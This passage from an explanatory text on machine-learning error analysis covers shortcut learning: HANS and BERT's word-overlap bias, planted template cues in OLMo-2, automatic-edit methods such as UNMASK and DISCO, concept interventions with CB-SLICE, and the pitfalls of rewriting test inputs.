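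McCoy and colleagues also chose words so that every noun could plausibly be the subject or object of the verb. Otherwise, a model could reject "The book read the student" just because it is absurd. They used only verbs that appeared at least 50 times in the training data in each construction the test needed, so BERT could not fail just because a use was new to it.

Adding 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, made BERT very accurate on HANS, while its accuracy on MNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%. BERT could therefore learn the distinctions, but the original training data had not taught them. This is stronger evidence about the cause than an improvement after training on examples selected by pattern, because the same kinds of sentence appear in HANS with different right answers.

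Some later models still show the bias. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, gets 98.9% of the entailment pairs right but only 42.3% of the others. These results don't show whether the far stronger models of late 2026 have the same bias.

A high score on the difficult half of HANS can also mislead. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), ordinary fine-tuned models answered "entailment" on 94.7% of the pairs. When the researchers added diagrams of each sentence's meaning to the text, the models answered "non-entailment" on about 87%. Half the pairs are entailments, so the models could not have scored above about 63% overall, with or without the diagrams. The models given diagrams would still appear fixed to anyone who tested only the non-entailment pairs, where the shortcut fails.

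### Planting a link between sentence pattern and subject

Researchers who control the training data can create a misleading feature and see whether a model learns it. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* with OLMo-2, a family of open language models. They took facts from Wikipedia, such as the country a city is in or the genre of a work, and gave each type of fact its own sequence of parts of speech. For countries, a training sentence might be "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". They kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the topic.

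They trained models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 such examples. Then they tested each fact in its own template and in the template of another domain:

| Wording of the test | Own template | Another domain's template |
|---|---|---|
| Same words as in training | 92–94% | 40–51% |
| Synonyms | 91–93% | 40–43% |
| Antonyms | 90–93% | 41–56% |
| Random words with the same parts of speech | 13–24% | 24–27% |
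| Paraphrase with a different structure | 53–84% | 44–63% |

The ranges cover the three model sizes. A foreign template roughly halved accuracy, and it affected the largest model at least as much as the smallest. Replacing words with their opposites in the original template barely changed accuracy. Because the researchers assigned the templates themselves, no outside confounder could have created the link between template and accuracy.

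It is less clear exactly what the models learned. If they identified the domain from the sequence of parts of speech alone, random words in that sequence should still have helped, but accuracy was no higher than in a foreign template. The effect seems to require a reasonably fluent sentence as well.

The drop is also not a clear sign of failure. Because the wording was vague, the template was the main clue to *which* fact about Paris the researchers wanted. When "Paris" appears in the template used for genres, a model has no obvious reason to name the country. The models may have learned the only rule that made sense of their training data.

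Shaib and colleagues looked for the same effect in finished models. On a test of sentiment in tweets, GPT-4o's accuracy with synonyms was 69% "in-domain" and 36% "cross-domain". But here they called a template in-domain for an example if the model had answered the example correctly using that template, and cross-domain if it had not. A model that fails with one wording will often fail again with synonyms swapped in, so we would expect a gap even if domains played no role. Shaib and colleagues do call their GPT-4o results speculative, but their reason is that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm what the model was trained on.

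### Automatic edits

Writing templates or rules for dozens of candidate features takes a lot of work, but language models can now do much of it. *UNMASK* looks for features linked to an answer, not directly to errors. In MNLI, for example, the odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains "never". A model trained on this dataset may or may not use the word as a clue.

UNMASK tests this in four steps:

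1. A language model proposes features as short programs that return true or false for any text.
2. The features have to pass Fisher's exact test with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, then pass again on held-out data.
3. GPT-4o makes a small edit that removes the feature but keeps the right answer. The short program checks that the feature is gone, and a second language model checks the meaning.
4. The tested model runs on both versions, and a feature counts as a cause if its removal significantly lowers the probability of the linked answer.

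The final comparison for entailment included ten features. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, which did not rely on clues to contradiction that BERT used. The edits confirmed no features for sentiment.

If a text contains more than one feature, the edits normally remove several at once. When "never" and high word overlap disappear together, either could have caused a change in the prediction, but the change may be attributed to both. For toxic comments, the researchers also tried a stricter version that removes one feature and keeps the others.

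Zhang, Setty and colleagues (2024), in *DISCO*, reverse the procedure by keeping a phrase and changing the text around it. One sentiment classifier tended to predict "negative" when a text contained "because he's". They put the phrase into other contexts that left the classifier undecided on their own, and the classifier still predicted "negative". The phrase expresses no sentiment, so the classifier should not have learned to rely on it.

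### Changing a concept inside the model

An intervention can also change the model's internal description of the input instead of the input itself. *CB-SLICE* does this for images, using *concept bottleneck models*. These models first predict nameable concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake" in a photo of a bird, and then use those predictions to choose an answer. A researcher can overwrite a predicted concept and see how the answer changes.

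To find the concepts behind a set of errors, CB-SLICE gives each one a score:

$$T = (1-c)\,D(\hat y_0 \,\|\, \hat y) + c\,D(\hat y_1 \,\|\, \hat y)$$

Here $c$ is the probability the model assigns to the concept, and $\hat y$ is its original prediction. $\hat y_0$ and $\hat y_1$ are its predictions when the concept is set to absent and present, respectively, and $D$ measures how different two predictions are. The program keeps the highest-scoring concepts, clusters the errors by them, and names each cluster after the concepts that most affect which cluster an image falls into.

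In one cluster, the model had mistaken land birds for water birds. The watery background alone doesn't explain these mistakes well, since the model got about 80% of land birds on water right. CB-SLICE pointed to another error that a count of backgrounds would have missed. The model had wrongly predicted "medium size", a concept that belonged to water birds in about 94% of cases.

On four datasets with known weak groups, 78% to 100% of the ten most typical images in the best-matching cluster belonged to the right group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. But if the model gives a concept a probability of 95% and is wrong, the score gives the effect of correcting it a weight of only 5%. The score also does not account for whether the new answer is right. Setting each concept to its true value and counting the errors that disappear would be more direct.

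The method needs concept labels and a model built in this way. For text, the model would first predict whether a sentence contains features such as a passive or a negation, then answer from those predictions alone. Ordinary language models don't work like this, so an explanation of the concept-based model's errors might not apply to them.

### Where rewriting goes wrong

Rewriting a passive sentence in the active voice also shortens it and reverses the order of the nouns, so any of these three changes could explain a fall in the error rate. An analyst can partly separate them with a sentence like "It was the panther that the tiger punched", which has an active verb but still names the panther first. Many passives, such as "the panther was punched", have no obvious active version because the analyst would have to invent an attacker.

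Some edits make the original gold label wrong. Removing "not" from a review, for example, usually reverses its sentiment. Replacing "not happy" with "unhappy" preserves the meaning, but only swaps one form of negation for another. UNMASK uses a language model to catch changes in meaning, and that model may make errors on the same sentences as the model under test.

Some rewrites produce odd text. One participant in the Errudite study suspected that BiDAF gave overlong answers to "why" questions, and replaced "why" and the verb after it with "What is the reason that". This turns "Why is Priestley usually given credit" into "What is the reason that Priestley usually given credit", which lacks the second "is" it needs. Of 151 rewritten questions, 46 got shorter answers and 19 got better ones. We can't tell how many more answers would have improved if the questions had been grammatical. A few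 participants worried about side effects of this kind.

Damaged text can also shift a model's general preference for one answer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), deleting all the nouns from MNLI's sentences lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy by 28.2 points. But the model also gave its most frequent answer to 65% of the pairs, up from 38%. Correcting for this shift reduced the drop to 20.9 points, so about a quarter of the apparent effect came from the shift. Comparing an edit with a harmless one of similar size, such as replacing a few words with synonyms, would help to reveal such effects.

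Finally, a real cause may account for very few of the original errors. For example, only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training examples (0.07%) contradict BERT's word-overlap shortcut. If the test data are similar, getting every such pair wrong would add less than 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. BERT's error rate on MNLI was about 16%, so this shortcut in its strict form could explain at most one error in 200. To measure a feature's share of the errors that users encounter, an analyst has to edit a random sample of ordinary texts and count the net change in errors.
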